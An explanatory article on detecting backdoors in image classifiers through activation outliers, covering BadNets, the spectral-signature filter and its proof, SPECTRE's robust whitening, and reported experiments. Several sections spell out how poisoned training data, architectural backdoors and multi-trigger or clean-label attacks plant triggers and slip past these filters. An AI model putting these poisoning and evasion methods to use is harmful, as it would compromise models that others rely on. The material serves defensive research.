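# Outlier detection on activations as a defence against backdoored image classifiers, and how batch-level attacks may evade it

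## What a backdoor is and what an activation detector looks at

A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a machine-learning model. The model works normally until an input contains a secret trigger, and then it gives an output the attacker chose in advance. In image classification, where a neural network takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, the trigger can be a small patch, a faint overlay or a slight warping of the whole picture. The attacker usually has to plant the behaviour and later present the trigger. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control of both training and test data.

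An ordinary accuracy test does not expose a backdoor, because the test pictures do not contain the trigger. One family of defences therefore inspects the network's internal values, called activations. These defences use outlier detection. They run many pictures through the network, record the activations each one produces, and flag the pictures whose activations lie far from the rest.

### A sticker on a stop sign

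The standard example comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which used 8,612 pictures of US road signs, sorted into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The researchers copied some of the stop signs in the training set, added a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note to each copy, labelled the copies as speed limits, and trained the network on copies and originals together. The yellow square is the trigger, each altered copy is a poisoned sample, and "speed limit" is the target class, the label that the attacker wants triggered pictures to receive.

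The resulting network read 90.3% of stickered stop signs as speed limits. On clean signs its average accuracy was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network that had never met the poison. The three researchers also stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled it a speed limit with 95% confidence. (They took the note down afterwards.)

The average hides a drop in accuracy on clean speed-limit signs, from 88.3% to 82.9%. A user who compared the network class by class with an unpoisoned one might have noticed, but users rarely have an unpoisoned network, and a patch can do much less damage to clean accuracy. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) poisoned about 150 of the 50,000 small training pictures (0.3%) in CIFAR-10, a ten-class benchmark. The network's clean accuracy was 94.7%, the same as an unpoisoned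 network's, and the trigger worked 100% of the time.

A backdoored network stays accurate on clean pictures because training adjusts its weights to reduce total error over the training set, and nearly all of that set still has correct labels. The network also has to fit the poisoned copies, in which a sign with a yellow square is labelled a speed limit. No clean picture is a counterexample to that rule, so the network can learn it and still classify ordinary signs correctly.

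In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters pictures that already belong to the target class and keeps their labels, so checking the labels against the pictures reveals nothing wrong. NIST notes that such attacks typically need more poisoned samples than attacks that relabel pictures.

### Why activations and not pixels

A neural network is a stack of layers, and each layer turns the numbers it receives into new numbers for the next. In the notation of Gu and colleagues, the activations of layer *i* are a_i = φ(w_i · a_(i−1) + b_i), where a_0 is the image, w_i and b_i are the weights and biases learned in training, and φ is a simple non-linear function. The activations of a late layer form a vector, often of several hundred numbers or more, and a final linear layer converts the last such vector into a score for each class. Researchers commonly treat the layers before this final one as a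 feature extractor, and their output as the network's representation of the image.

A backdoored network gives a stickered stop sign the same label as a genuine speed-limit sign. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) argued that the reasons for the label differ, and that activations should show the difference. The network detects features of speed-limit signs in the genuine sign, but features of a stop sign plus the sticker in the stickered one. Gu and colleagues had already found some evidence of this in one of their road-sign networks, where three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer fired only when the trigger was present. The trigger did not affect the other neurons.

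Poisoned images are harder to tell from clean ones by their pixels than by their activations. A sticker changes a small part of a picture, while two clean photographs of the same sign can differ almost everywhere, in light, angle and background. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) applied the same statistical test to raw images and to activations. The poisoned and clean groups overlapped in the raw images but separated in the activations. Their explanation is that amplifying any cue that predicts the label helps a network classify images, and the trigger alone is a strong predictor.

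Chen and colleagues measured the gap on handwritten digits. When 10% of each class was poisoned, sorting a class's raw images into two clusters separated poisoned from clean images with 58.6% accuracy, whereas labelling every image clean would have scored about 90%. The same procedure on activations was close to 100% accurate. With 33% poisoned, accuracy on raw images rose to 90.8%, still well below that on activations.

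*Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) gives two possible explanations for why the groups separate. The first is that the network must learn an excessively strong signal for the trigger, because that signal has to override everything else in the picture that points to the true class. The second is that the network learns a separate shortcut for the poisoned pictures that ignores what they depict, so their activations need not be close to those of clean pictures. Both explanations are heuristic, and neither implies that separation must happen. When Tajalli and colleagues measured ten attacks, patches and blended overlays left large traces in activations, while attacks designed to reduce separation left small ones.

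### Cleaning a training set, screening an input

Defenders use activations for two jobs. In training-set cleaning, the defender trains a network on the suspect data, records the activations of every training picture, removes the pictures that score as outliers, and trains a new network on the rest. The first network is used only to find the pictures to remove. It must have learned the backdoor, because its response to the trigger is what separates poisoned pictures from clean ones. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, removed the pictures that their detector had flagged and retrained, and the trigger then worked less than 1% of the time on each of three datasets. When they instead removed the same number from each class at random, it still worked about 60% of the time or more.

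Input screening happens after deployment, when the defender wants to know whether an incoming picture carries a trigger. The defender scores the picture without retraining the network, and refuses it or holds it back if the score is too high. Mistakes have different consequences here than in cleaning the training data. During cleaning, a false alarm loses one training picture among thousands, and a few missed poisoned pictures may be too few to implant a backdoor. During screening, a false alarm turns away a legitimate user, and a miss is a successful attack. Screening also delays every prediction, a drawback that *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists alongside false alarms.

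In either job, the detector scores a sample relative to a pool, the set of samples from which it computes its mean, variance or clusters. For training-set cleaning, the pool is usually all the pictures that share a label. For screening, it may be a trusted reference set of pictures known to be clean, or the current batch, a group of pictures that the network processes together. If the detector takes its baseline from the batch, whoever sends the pictures has some influence over that baseline. The term "batch-level attack" covers several mechanisms that have little in common except that their effect or concealment depends on how samples are grouped and not on one image alone.

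### Where the attacker sits

The weakest attacker only supplies data. This could be a dishonest curator, a crowd worker, or someone who uploads a poisoned dataset to a public repository, a case that *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) describes. The victim trains the network, so the defender has the training set, the training procedure and the finished network, which is everything a training-set filter needs. However, the defender may not have any pictures known to be clean. Yang and colleagues assume a small trusted set, by default 30 pictures per class, whereas Chen and colleagues and Tran and colleagues don't require one.

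A stronger attacker controls the training. Someone without enough computing power sends a dataset and a network design to a cloud service and gets back trained weights. In Gu and colleagues' model, the customer checks accuracy on held-out pictures and accepts the network if it reaches a target. The service can add poisoned pictures, change the training settings or write weights by hand. The customer may still have the dataset they sent, but that copy is clean, so filtering it cannot find any poisoned pictures the service added. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues' (2024) survey of methods for removing backdoors, *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, accordingly gives the defender the network and a small set of clean pictures, but no poisoned ones.

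The third attacker supplies the finished model. This is a realistic case, since Dunnett and colleagues cite an industry survey in which 48.1% of participants used third-party weights for training. Adapting a downloaded model does not necessarily remove a backdoor. Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a backdoored US sign classifier on clean Swedish signs, and the new network scored 74.9% on clean pictures and 61.6% on pictures with the trigger. Here the defender has the model and perhaps a few trusted pictures. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) assumes the defender has no trusted pictures. Such a defender can still try to detect a backdoor in the model, but has no samples to clean. If the supplier offers only a remote interface that returns labels, the defender cannot see the activations.

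The supplier can also hide the backdoor in the network's architecture (its wiring) rather than in its weights. Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, showed that such a backdoor can survive retraining from scratch. Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, report a controlled comparison by Langford and colleagues, who reset all the weights and retrained on clean data. The architectural backdoor still worked 96.2% of the time, compared with less than 2% for an ordinary BadNets-style backdoor. A victim can therefore hold the entire training set, with every picture in it clean, and still have a backdoored network.

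*Backdoor Learning*, a survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), describes much the same three positions and points out that the attacker's powers grow from the first to the last while the defender's shrink. A defence designed for a late position therefore also works in an earlier one. Training-set filters, however, do not carry over to later positions, which is a large restriction on a method that many papers present as a general defence.

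### Rates and scores

The poisoning rate is the share of the whole training set that is poisoned, while the pool fraction, ε, is the share of the detector's pool that is poisoned. When the pool is a single class, ε can be far larger than the poisoning rate. In one experiment by Tran and colleagues, 250 poisoned pictures made up 0.5% of the CIFAR-10 training set but about 5% of the class that received them.

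The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that the network classifies as the target label. It is measured before and after a defence is applied. An attack with a low success rate can look stealthy when it has mostly failed, because a backdoor that the network barely learned will leave little trace in the activations. For example, one attack designed to hide in activations succeeded on only 30.1% of triggered pictures in a version that Tajalli and colleagues ran on CIFAR-10 at a 5% poisoning rate.

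A detector's true positive rate is the share of poisoned pictures it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean pictures it flags by mistake. Because clean pictures vastly outnumber poisoned ones, even a modest false positive rate can mean that the detector flags more clean pictures than poisoned ones. Yang and colleagues tested nine detectors on CIFAR-10 with a patch trigger and a 1% poisoning rate, or 500 poisoned pictures. One detector flagged all 500, but it also flagged 11.3% of the clean pictures, or roughly 5,600.

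Both rates depend on where the defender sets the threshold, but AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. It is the probability that the detector scores a random poisoned sample above a random clean one. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. At 0, every poisoned sample looks more normal than every clean one, so a defender who removes the highest-scoring samples discards clean images and keeps the poisoned ones. AUROC does not account for how rare poisoned samples are, so a detector with a high AUROC can still raise many more false alarms than correct detections.

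### The premise

These detectors all assume that poisoned samples are a distinguishable minority of the pool. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that detecting backdoored examples is ill-defined without assumptions about the data or the attack, so every defence makes some, explicitly or implicitly. The assumption these detectors share has three parts, which can fail separately.

The latent separability assumption, named by Qi and colleagues, is that the poisoned and clean samples of the target class form separate clusters in activation space, while the samples of any other class form a single cluster. This held for the early attacks but may not hold for others, and an attacker who knows that the defender relies on it can try to break it.

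A detector without trusted pictures needs a rule for deciding which of two clusters is poisoned, and the rule is often based on size. In one version of their method, Chen and colleagues treat the smaller cluster as poisoned because they assume that the attacker cannot poison more than half of the data. The guarantee that Tran and colleagues prove also requires ε to be below one half. But NIST observes that filtering works better when the attack controls a relatively large fraction of the training data, and less well against stealthy attacks.

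The "present in the pool" condition fails when the attacker ran the training or designed the architecture. It can also fail in input screening. Childress and colleagues describe architectural backdoors that let one user change or read the predictions of other users whose pictures share a batch. The victim's picture in such an attack is clean, so a detector that scores it as clean is correct.

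## Spectral signatures

When the activations of a small group of poisoned images lie apart from those of the rest of their class, they stretch the class's distribution of activations in one direction. Tran and colleagues called this stretch a spectral signature. Their 2018 filter finds the direction of greatest stretch, scores each image by how far it lies along that direction, and removes the images with the highest scores. Researchers still use the filter as a baseline.

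### The filter step by step

The defender needs the suspect training set, a network to train on it, and an upper limit on the number of poisoned pictures. The procedure is then:

1. Train the network on the whole training set, poison included.
2. Take all the pictures that share one label, run them through the network, and record the activations of one late layer. Each picture x_i becomes a vector R(x_i) of d numbers.
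3. Compute the average of these vectors, R̂, and subtract it from each of them. Stack the results into a matrix M with one row per picture.
4. Compute the top right singular vector of M, written v. This is the direction, of length one, along which the centred activations vary most.
5. Give each picture the outlier score τ_i = ((R(x_i) − R̂) · v)², its squared distance from the average along v.
6. Remove the highest-scoring pictures, 1.5 times as many as the assumed number of poisoned ones.
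7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for every label, then train a new network from scratch on the pictures that remain.

Step 5 squares the distance because v and −v are equally valid singular vectors, so the poison may lie on either side of the average. Clean pictures far from the average on the side opposite the poison therefore also get high scores. The factor of 1.5 in step 6 leaves some room for clean pictures that outscore poisoned ones.

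Simpler scores work less well. When Tran and colleagues plotted 5,000 clean and 500 poisoned images by the length of their activation vectors, the two groups overlapped substantially. Projecting the activations onto a random direction did not separate them either. A vector's length combines variation in every direction, most of it unrelated to the trigger, and in a high-dimensional space a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the one that separates the groups.

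Some later work calls this method the "PCA defence" because v is the first principal component of the class's activations. *SPECTRE* (2021), which refines the filter, reports that the original works when there are at least 512 poisoned pictures.

### Where the extra variance comes from

Suppose that each picture in a class is poisoned with probability ε and clean otherwise. The activations of clean pictures follow a distribution D with mean μ_D and covariance matrix Σ_D, and those of poisoned pictures follow a distribution W with mean μ_W and covariance matrix Σ_W. For a distribution with covariance matrix Σ, the variance along a unit vector u is uᵀΣu. Let Δ = μ_D − μ_W.

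The filter does not know which pictures are clean, so it can only measure deviations from the mean of the whole pool, μ_F = (1−ε)μ_D + εμ_W. Subtracting this from each group's own mean gives

μ_D − μ_F = εΔ  and  μ_W − μ_F = −(1−ε)Δ.

The pooled mean therefore lies close to the clean group and far from the poisoned one. When one measures a group's spread around a point other than its own mean, the result is the group's covariance plus a term for the offset. For the clean group this is Σ_D + ε²ΔΔᵀ, and for the poisoned group it is Σ_W + (1−ε)²ΔΔᵀ, where ΔΔᵀ is a matrix that has variance along Δ and none in any perpendicular direction. To get the covariance of the pool, weight the groups by their shares and add them. The terms in ΔΔᵀ have the total weight (1−ε)ε² + ε(1−ε)², which simplifies to ε(1−ε), so

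Σ_F = (1−ε)Σ_D + εΣ_W + ε(1−ε)ΔΔᵀ.

The first two terms come from the spread within each group. The third, the spectral signature, exists only because the group means differ, and it adds ε(1−ε)|Δ|² to the variance along Δ. For example, if the clean group is centred at 0 on a number line and the poisoned group at 10, the third term adds 0.09 × 100 = 9 to the variance when 10% of the pool is poisoned, and about 1 when 1% is poisoned.

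A more general version of this result comes from robust statistics, the study of estimates that remain accurate when some of the data are corrupt. The University of Washington's *Lecture 4* (2025) proves that if a small fraction of outliers has moved the mean of otherwise well-behaved data a long way, the variance must be large in some direction. So if the variance is small in every direction, the mean is roughly right. If it is large in some direction, the outliers have had too much influence in that direction, and an algorithm can remove points along it.

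That certificate protects the mean, which is enough for estimating an average. Outliers that are too few or too close to the mean to shift it are harmless for that purpose, but in a backdoored class they can still plant the backdoor. The filter therefore relies on a method from an easier problem.

### How far apart the groups must be

Extra variance along Δ only helps if v points roughly along Δ and the scores along v then separate the groups. Tran and colleagues make this precise with a definition. D and W are ε-spectrally separable if there is some threshold t > 0 for which

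- the probability that a clean picture has |⟨X − μ_F, v⟩| > t is less than ε, and
- the probability that a poisoned picture has |⟨X − μ_F, v⟩| < t is less than ε.

Here X is the picture's activation vector, and ⟨X − μ_F, v⟩ is its signed distance from the pooled mean along v. Step 5 squares this distance.

If 500 of 5,000 pictures are poisoned, then ε = 0.1, and separability means that fewer than 450 clean pictures score above the threshold and fewer than 50 poisoned pictures score below it. In the worst case, the 450 clean pictures score higher than all the poisoned ones. The defender would then have to remove about 900 pictures to be sure of catching 450 poisoned ones, but the 1.5 rule removes only 750. Separability alone therefore does not justify the factor of 1.5, although this worst case is rare.

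The main lemma gives a sufficient condition for separability. Suppose that neither group has variance greater than σ² in any direction, and that ε is below one half. Then the groups are ε-spectrally separable if

|Δ|² ≥ 6σ²/ε.

The proof has two steps. The first shows that v leans towards Δ. Since v is the direction of greatest variance, the variance along v is at least the variance along Δ, which the covariance identity puts at ε(1−ε)|Δ|² or more. The same identity limits the variance along v to σ² + ε(1−ε)⟨v,Δ⟩², because the ordinary spread of the two groups contributes at most σ². Combining the two bounds gives

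⟨v,Δ⟩² ≥ |Δ|² − σ²/(ε(1−ε)).

By assumption σ² is at most ε|Δ|²/6, so the subtracted term is at most |Δ|²/(6(1−ε)), which is less than a third of |Δ|² when ε is below one half. Hence ⟨v,Δ⟩² is at least two thirds of |Δ|², which is at least 4σ²/ε. (The published lemma gives only 2σ²/ε, which is too weak for the next step, but its proof establishes the larger bound.) The two means are therefore at least 2σ/√ε apart along v.

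The second step uses Chebyshev's inequality. For any distribution with variance σ², a sample lies more than k from the mean with probability at most σ²/k². Setting k = σ/√ε makes this bound ε. So along v, all but a fraction ε of the clean pictures lie within σ/√ε of their mean, and the same holds for the poisoned pictures and their mean. With the means 2σ/√ε apart, the two intervals do not overlap.

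The published proof has a small gap in this last step. The filter measures distance from the pooled mean, which the poison shifts towards itself, so the relevant separation is (1−2ε) times the distance between the means. The proof omits that factor. The omission is harmless when poison makes up no more than about 5% of the pool, but at 10% the argument needs a constant of about 7.4 instead of 6. Tran and colleagues note that they did not try to optimise the constants, and the correction does not change the result's interpretation. Their finite-sample version uses a constant of 10 and needs a larger pool for longer activation vectors.

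If σ² = 1, the two means must be √60, or about 7.7, apart at ε = 0.1, and √600, or about 24.5, apart at ε = 0.01. The signature depends on the poison's fraction of the pool as well as its distance, so a tenth as much poison has to lie about three times as far away.

When the condition holds, poisoned pictures score much higher than clean ones. With ε = 0.1, a distance of 7.7 and v pointing exactly along Δ, the pooled mean lies 0.8 from the clean mean and 7.0 from the poisoned mean. A typical clean picture has a squared score of at most about 1.6, and a typical poisoned one has a squared score of about 49.

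If the distance stays at 7.7 but the poisoned fraction of the pool falls to 1%, the poison adds only 0.6 to the variance along Δ. Suppose clean pictures have a variance of 0.2 along Δ and 1 along some other direction, say lighting. The total variance along Δ is then about 0.8, so the top singular vector follows lighting instead, and the filter removes the brightest and darkest pictures. The poison may still lie far outside the clean group along Δ, but the filter doesn't score pictures in that direction.

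### What the 2018 experiments found

Tran and colleagues tested the filter on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training pictures per class. They picked eight pairs of classes, four by hand and four at random. In one pair, the trigger was meant to make the network classify aeroplanes as birds. Each trigger was a single pixel, an X or an L, with a random position and colour. For each trigger they added either 250 or 500 poisoned pictures to the target class. They give these amounts as 5% and 10% of the 5,000 clean pictures, so the poisoned pictures make up 4.8% and 9.1% of the enlarged class.

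The network was a ResNet, a standard design for image classification. The filter worked on many of the network's later layers, and the reported results are from the layer where it removed the most poison on average. A real defender could not choose a layer this way, because that requires knowing which pictures are poisoned.

The table shows four of the triggers. The last column is the rate at which a network trained only on clean data mislabels triggered pictures as the target class, so it is the lowest rate one could reasonably hope for.

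| Target class | Poisoned pictures added | Attack success before filtering | Poisoned pictures left | Attack success after retraining | Clean network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bird | 250 | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| bird | 500 | 89.8% | 7 | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| cat | 250 | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| cat | 500 | 92.0% | 0 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| frog | 250 | 88.8% | 10 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| frog | 500 | 93.7% | 3 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
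| horse | 250 | 99.8% | 0 | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| horse | 500 | 99.8% | 0 | 1.2% | 0.8% |

The filter's worst result of the 18 listed was on the bird trigger, where it missed 57 of 250 poisoned pictures. Those 57 were too few to reinstall the backdoor, and the attack's success rate still fell to 2.0%. With 500 poisoned pictures, the filter never missed more than 7. Accuracy on clean pictures was always between about 92% and 93%, the same as for a network trained on clean data.

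The filter did worst when the attack was weak. With 250 poisoned pictures, it missed more than one of them for five triggers, all of which had worked on fewer than 90% of triggered pictures before filtering. This fits the mathematics, since a half-learned trigger probably moves the activations a shorter distance, and it means some of the attacks were not very good tests of the filter. A conference reviewer pointed out that the paper describes 250 poisoned pictures as enough for a successful attack but also says they were not enough for its own illustrated examples.

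Tran and colleagues also measured the signature directly. In the bird class, poisoning raised the top singular value of the centred activations from 1,194 to 1,613, but the second only from 1,116 to 1,207. In a class of cats with poisoned cars, the top value rose from 1,017 to 1,884 and the second from 892 to 1,031. The top two values are close in the clean classes, so a direction needs only a modest amount of extra variance to become the top one.

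A rough check with these figures suggests that neither the birds nor the cats meet the lemma's condition. Adding the poisoned aeroplanes moved the mean of the bird class by 6.2, which equals ε|Δ| by the derivation above. Of the two amounts of poison, only 500 pictures is consistent with the singular values, so ε is 0.091 and |Δ| is about 68. The top singular value of the clean birds gives σ ≈ 1,194/√5,000 ≈ 17, so the lemma would require a distance of about 137, twice the actual one. For the cats, the distance is about 81 and the lemma would require about 117.

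So the filter succeeded in cases that its guarantee does not cover. Bounds based on Chebyshev's inequality are often loose in this way because they have to hold for the worst possible distribution. The lemma explains why the filter can work and how detection gets harder as ε shrinks, but it does not predict where the filter will fail.

Tran and colleagues repeated the experiments on VGG, an older network design, with similar results. They report only the runs with 500 poisoned pictures, because 250 often failed to install a backdoor. In the worst run, the filter missed 23 of the 500.

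### Clean pictures that look like poison

The covariance identity applies to any subgroup with a different mean, so a group of unusual clean images adds variance in the same way as a group of poisoned ones. The reviewers of Tran and colleagues' paper saw this as its main weakness. A class such as "mammals" might contain bears, dogs and cats, and they asked whether the filter would mistake one of these groups for poison.

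If a class is split evenly between two natural kinds of image, the identity implies that the difference between their means adds 0.25 times its squared length to the variance, which is the largest weight ε(1−ε) can give. Poison at a pool fraction of 9% has a weight of only 0.083. All else being equal, the poison mean must therefore lie about 1.7 times as far from the clean mean as the two natural means lie from each other before poison dominates the top direction. At a pool fraction of 1%, it must lie five times as far.

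In the published paper's one test of this, Tran and colleagues merged the cats and dogs of CIFAR-10 into a single class called "pets". They planted backdoors by labelling triggered cars as pets and, in other runs, triggered pets as cars. The filter removed every poisoned picture in all eight runs with pets as the target, and missed at most 6 with cars as the target. After retraining, the triggers worked on no more than 0.3% of pictures in any run.

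This is good evidence that a class with two natural subgroups does not automatically defeat the filter. But the poison in the harder direction was pictures of cars, which differ from cats and dogs in content as well as in carrying a trigger. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about poison that resembles the class it joins. It also didn't test small groups of unusual but legitimate pictures, which resemble poison more closely than two equal subgroups do.

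One reviewer was still unconvinced after reading the researchers' reply. The reviewer wrote that Great Danes and chihuahuas look very different, but there is a spectrum of breeds between them, so dogs are a class with high variance rather than separate subgroups. Two reviewers also objected that nobody had tested the filter against an attacker who knows about it. Clean outliers were still a concern in November 2026, when Yang and colleagues gave them as a reason for building a new detector. They argued that statistics computed over a whole class can flag harmless variation and miss poison that blends in.

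### Guessing ε, and paying for it in every class

The filter needs to be given the number of poisoned images, which a defender does not normally know. A guess that is too low leaves poison in the training set, and one that is too high removes clean data. Tran and colleagues used the true number, which they knew because they had planted the poison themselves. SPECTRE has a similar problem, and when Yang and colleagues used it for comparison, they supplied both the target class and the number of poisoned images.

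The defender does not know the target class either, so the filter removes the same number of pictures from every class. With 500 poisoned pictures in one class of CIFAR-10, it removes 750 pictures from each of the ten classes, or 7,500 in total. Even if it catches all the poison, it discards 7,000 clean pictures, 14% of the clean data. The filter does not test whether a class contains poison, so it would remove just as many pictures from an entirely clean dataset.

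Removing clean images along with the poisoned ones did not reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10. It might matter more where data are scarce, or where the network learns most from the unusual images that the filter tends to remove. Average accuracy is a poor measure of this loss, because unusual images are also rare in the test set.

The spread of removals over classes affects how to interpret later evaluations. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, reran the 2018 score with a small white square as the trigger. Raw scores are not comparable between classes, so Tamang replaced each with its percentile within its class.

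One test used 4,708 chest X-rays in two classes, 235 of them poisoned. The AUROC was 0.941, but the 235 highest-ranked images included only 31% of the poisoned ones. Those 235 images were roughly the top 5% of each class. The top 5% of the target class is about 72 images, so even if all of them were poisoned, they would make up only 31% of the poison. The ranking within the target class was therefore about as good as it could be, and the false alarms came from the clean class.

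On CIFAR-10, Tamang measured AUROCs of 0.934, 0.811 and 0.545 at poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, which correspond to 9%, 33% and 50% of the target class. Percentile scores also limit these AUROCs. Every clean class has its own top percentiles, so even a perfect ranking within the target class would give only about 0.96, 0.85 and 0.78. Relative to those limits, the 2018 score did well at the two lower rates, but it fell close to chance at 10%, where half of the target class was poisoned and the lemma no longer applies.

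Reviewers in 2018 asked about the computing resources needed for the singular value decomposition, which produces v. In Tamang's runs, each CIFAR-10 class gave a matrix of about 5,000 by 8,192 numbers, and the default routine in a common software library ran out of memory on it. A different routine solved the problem, so the decomposition is inconvenient but feasible at this scale.

Poorly chosen settings can make the filter useless. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Signature in Code Backdoor Detection, how far are we?*, studied the filter on models that process computer code, not images. They varied the number of singular vectors used in the score, the share of data removed, and the model that supplies the activations. The settings used in earlier work were not the best in two thirds of the attack scenarios. In one scenario with a 5% poisoning rate, the backdoor still worked every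 time after filtering with the usual settings, but only 4.29% of the time with better settings.

No configuration was best in every case, and the best choice depended partly on whether the poisoning rate was high or low. Le and colleagues suggest ways to estimate which applies, but the defender is still guessing at a rate the attacker controls. They also found that the share of poison removed was only weakly related to whether the backdoor survived retraining, so even a defender who knows that share cannot judge a configuration by it alone.

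*SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) criticises filters that use no verified examples, including spectral signatures, because they tend to discard large amounts of clean data to catch the poison. That loss may be acceptable when they do catch it, as they did in 2018. *Checkerboard* (2026) describes a clean-label attack, with a faint pattern as the trigger, that the filter missed entirely. The filter removed 15% of the clean pictures on CIFAR-10 and 19% on a 100-class set of larger photographs, but none of the poisoned ones on either. Removing 15% of the CIFAR-10 pictures at random would have caught about 15% of the poison. The poisoned pictures therefore lay closer to the middle of their class than ordinary clean pictures did, along the direction that the filter examined.

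## Robust estimation when the poison signal is weak

The 2018 filter can miss a small amount of poison because clean activations vary much more in some directions, such as those that reflect lighting, than in others. *SPECTRE*, a 2021 method by Jonathan Hayase and colleagues, estimates how clean activations vary and rescales all the activations to cancel that variation.

### Poison in a quiet direction

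Suppose that a picture's activations consist of only two numbers, x and y. The clean pictures are centred at (0, 0), with a standard deviation of 10 along x, perhaps because of lighting, and 1 along y. The poisoned pictures make up 5% of the pool and are centred at (0, 6), with the same standard deviations. If both groups are Gaussian, a cut at y = 3 misclassifies only about one picture in 740 from each group.

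By the covariance identity, the poison raises the variance along y from 1 to 1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 36, or about 2.7. The variance along x is 100, so the top singular vector points along x, where clean and poisoned pictures look the same. The filter removes the 7.5% of pictures with the most extreme x and catches about 7.5% of the poison, no better than random removal. The poison would have to lie about 46 units from the clean centre, instead of 6, for y to become the top direction.

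Dividing each number by its standard deviation among clean pictures fixes this. The variance along x falls to 1, the variance along y stays at 2.7, and y becomes the top direction. The average squared score is then about 33 for a poisoned picture and 1 for a clean one. This rescaling is called whitening, and for longer activation vectors the formula is h̃ = Σ^(−1/2)(h − μ), where h is a picture's activation vector and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix of the clean pictures. Whitened clean pictures have a variance of 1 in every direction, so a direction with much higher variance probably contains something other than clean pictures.

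The defender does not know μ and Σ, and computing them from the whole pool does not work. In the example, the pool's standard deviation along y is 1.65 instead of 1. Dividing by it gives y a variance of exactly 1, the same as x, so there is no longer a top direction. Statisticians call this masking, because the outliers distort the statistics used to detect them.

Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, prove that neither skipping whitening nor whitening with the pool's own covariance works in general. In their construction, clean activations have a large variance in every direction but one, and all the poison sits at a single point along that low-variance direction. Without whitening, a larger clean variance turns the direction of greatest variance further away from the poison. The poisoned samples then score close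 to zero, so the filter removes clean samples and the poisoned share of the pool rises. Whitening with the pool's own covariance makes the variance equal in every direction, so the top direction is in effect random. In d dimensions, a random direction captures on average only 1/d of the squared distance between the clean and poisoned groups.

### Estimating the clean covariance from a contaminated pool

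A defender with trusted pictures could compute the covariance from them. *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (Dong, Hopkins and Li, 2019) does this in its image experiments, using about 5,000 fresh clean pictures. Hayase and colleagues assume no trusted pictures, so they need an estimate that stays accurate when part of the pool is poisoned.

Robust estimation is easy in one dimension, because a few bad values can move the mean arbitrarily far but barely move the median. In many dimensions, the classical equivalents of the median are too slow to compute. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Kamath et al., 2017) gives a method that is fast enough to use. The method repeatedly looks for a statistic on which the pool departs from a Gaussian, removes the samples responsible, and recomputes the covariance.

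For example, the contaminated pool above has a mean of 0.3 and a variance of 2.7 along y. A Gaussian with those values would put about 0.03% of pictures beyond y = 6, but 2.5% of the pool lies there. Because of this excess, the procedure can discard the extreme pictures and start again with a smaller variance. The full method searches over all quadratic functions of the activations, not just one direction, and stops when none varies much more than it would under a Gaussian.

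The covariance step needs data with a mean of zero, but the mean is still unknown at that point. The algorithm therefore pairs up samples, subtracts one from the other and divides by √2, which cancels the mean and preserves the covariance. However, a pair is contaminated if either member is, so the contaminated share nearly doubles. The algorithm then whitens the samples with the estimated covariance and uses a similar loop to estimate the mean.

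### Several triggers, several directions

Whitening makes a weak signal easier to detect, but an attacker can also split the signal among several triggers. In an m-way attack, each poisoned image carries one of m different triggers, all with the same target label. If the network responds to each trigger differently, the poisoned images form m smaller groups in different directions from the clean images, rather than one group on one side.

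Suppose that the activations are whitened, that poison makes up a fraction ε of the pool, and that each trigger's group of poisoned images lies a distance δ from the clean mean, in a direction orthogonal to those of the other groups. A single trigger adds ε(1−ε)δ² to the variance along its direction. When the poison is split equally among m triggers, it adds at most εδ²/m to the variance in any direction. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 6, going from one trigger to three cuts the largest contribution from 1.7 to 0.6, even though the poison fraction and each poisoned image's distance from the clean mean are unchanged.

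A filter that scores only the top direction can therefore miss the poison in two ways. The poison is less likely to determine that direction, and if one group does determine it, the other groups lie at right angles to it and get ordinary scores. Dong and colleagues point out that such a filter may need as many rounds as there are dimensions, because it has to find the directions one at a time. This first way of spreading contamination is over directions in activation space, and it does not depend on which pictures share a batch.

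Real networks behave somewhat like this. In *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere*, Li, He and colleagues (2024) planted ten kinds of trigger in CIFAR-10, each in 1% of the training set and all with the same target class. The triggers worked 98.5% of the time on average, and plots of the activations showed separate clusters for different triggers. The experiment did not test activation filters.

Chatterjee, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence in *Lightweight Spectral Subspace Filtering for Trojan-Resilient AI Inference Engines*. They used pictures known to carry the triggers to find the directions in which the triggers shift a network's activations, then damped those directions at run time. In a network with four triggers, damping one direction left an attack success rate of 50%, and damping ten left 1.9%. Defenders rarely have such pictures, so this is better evidence of how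 the signal is spread across directions than of how well the defence would work in practice. Chatterjee and colleagues note that an attacker could spread the signal over more directions than the defence damps.

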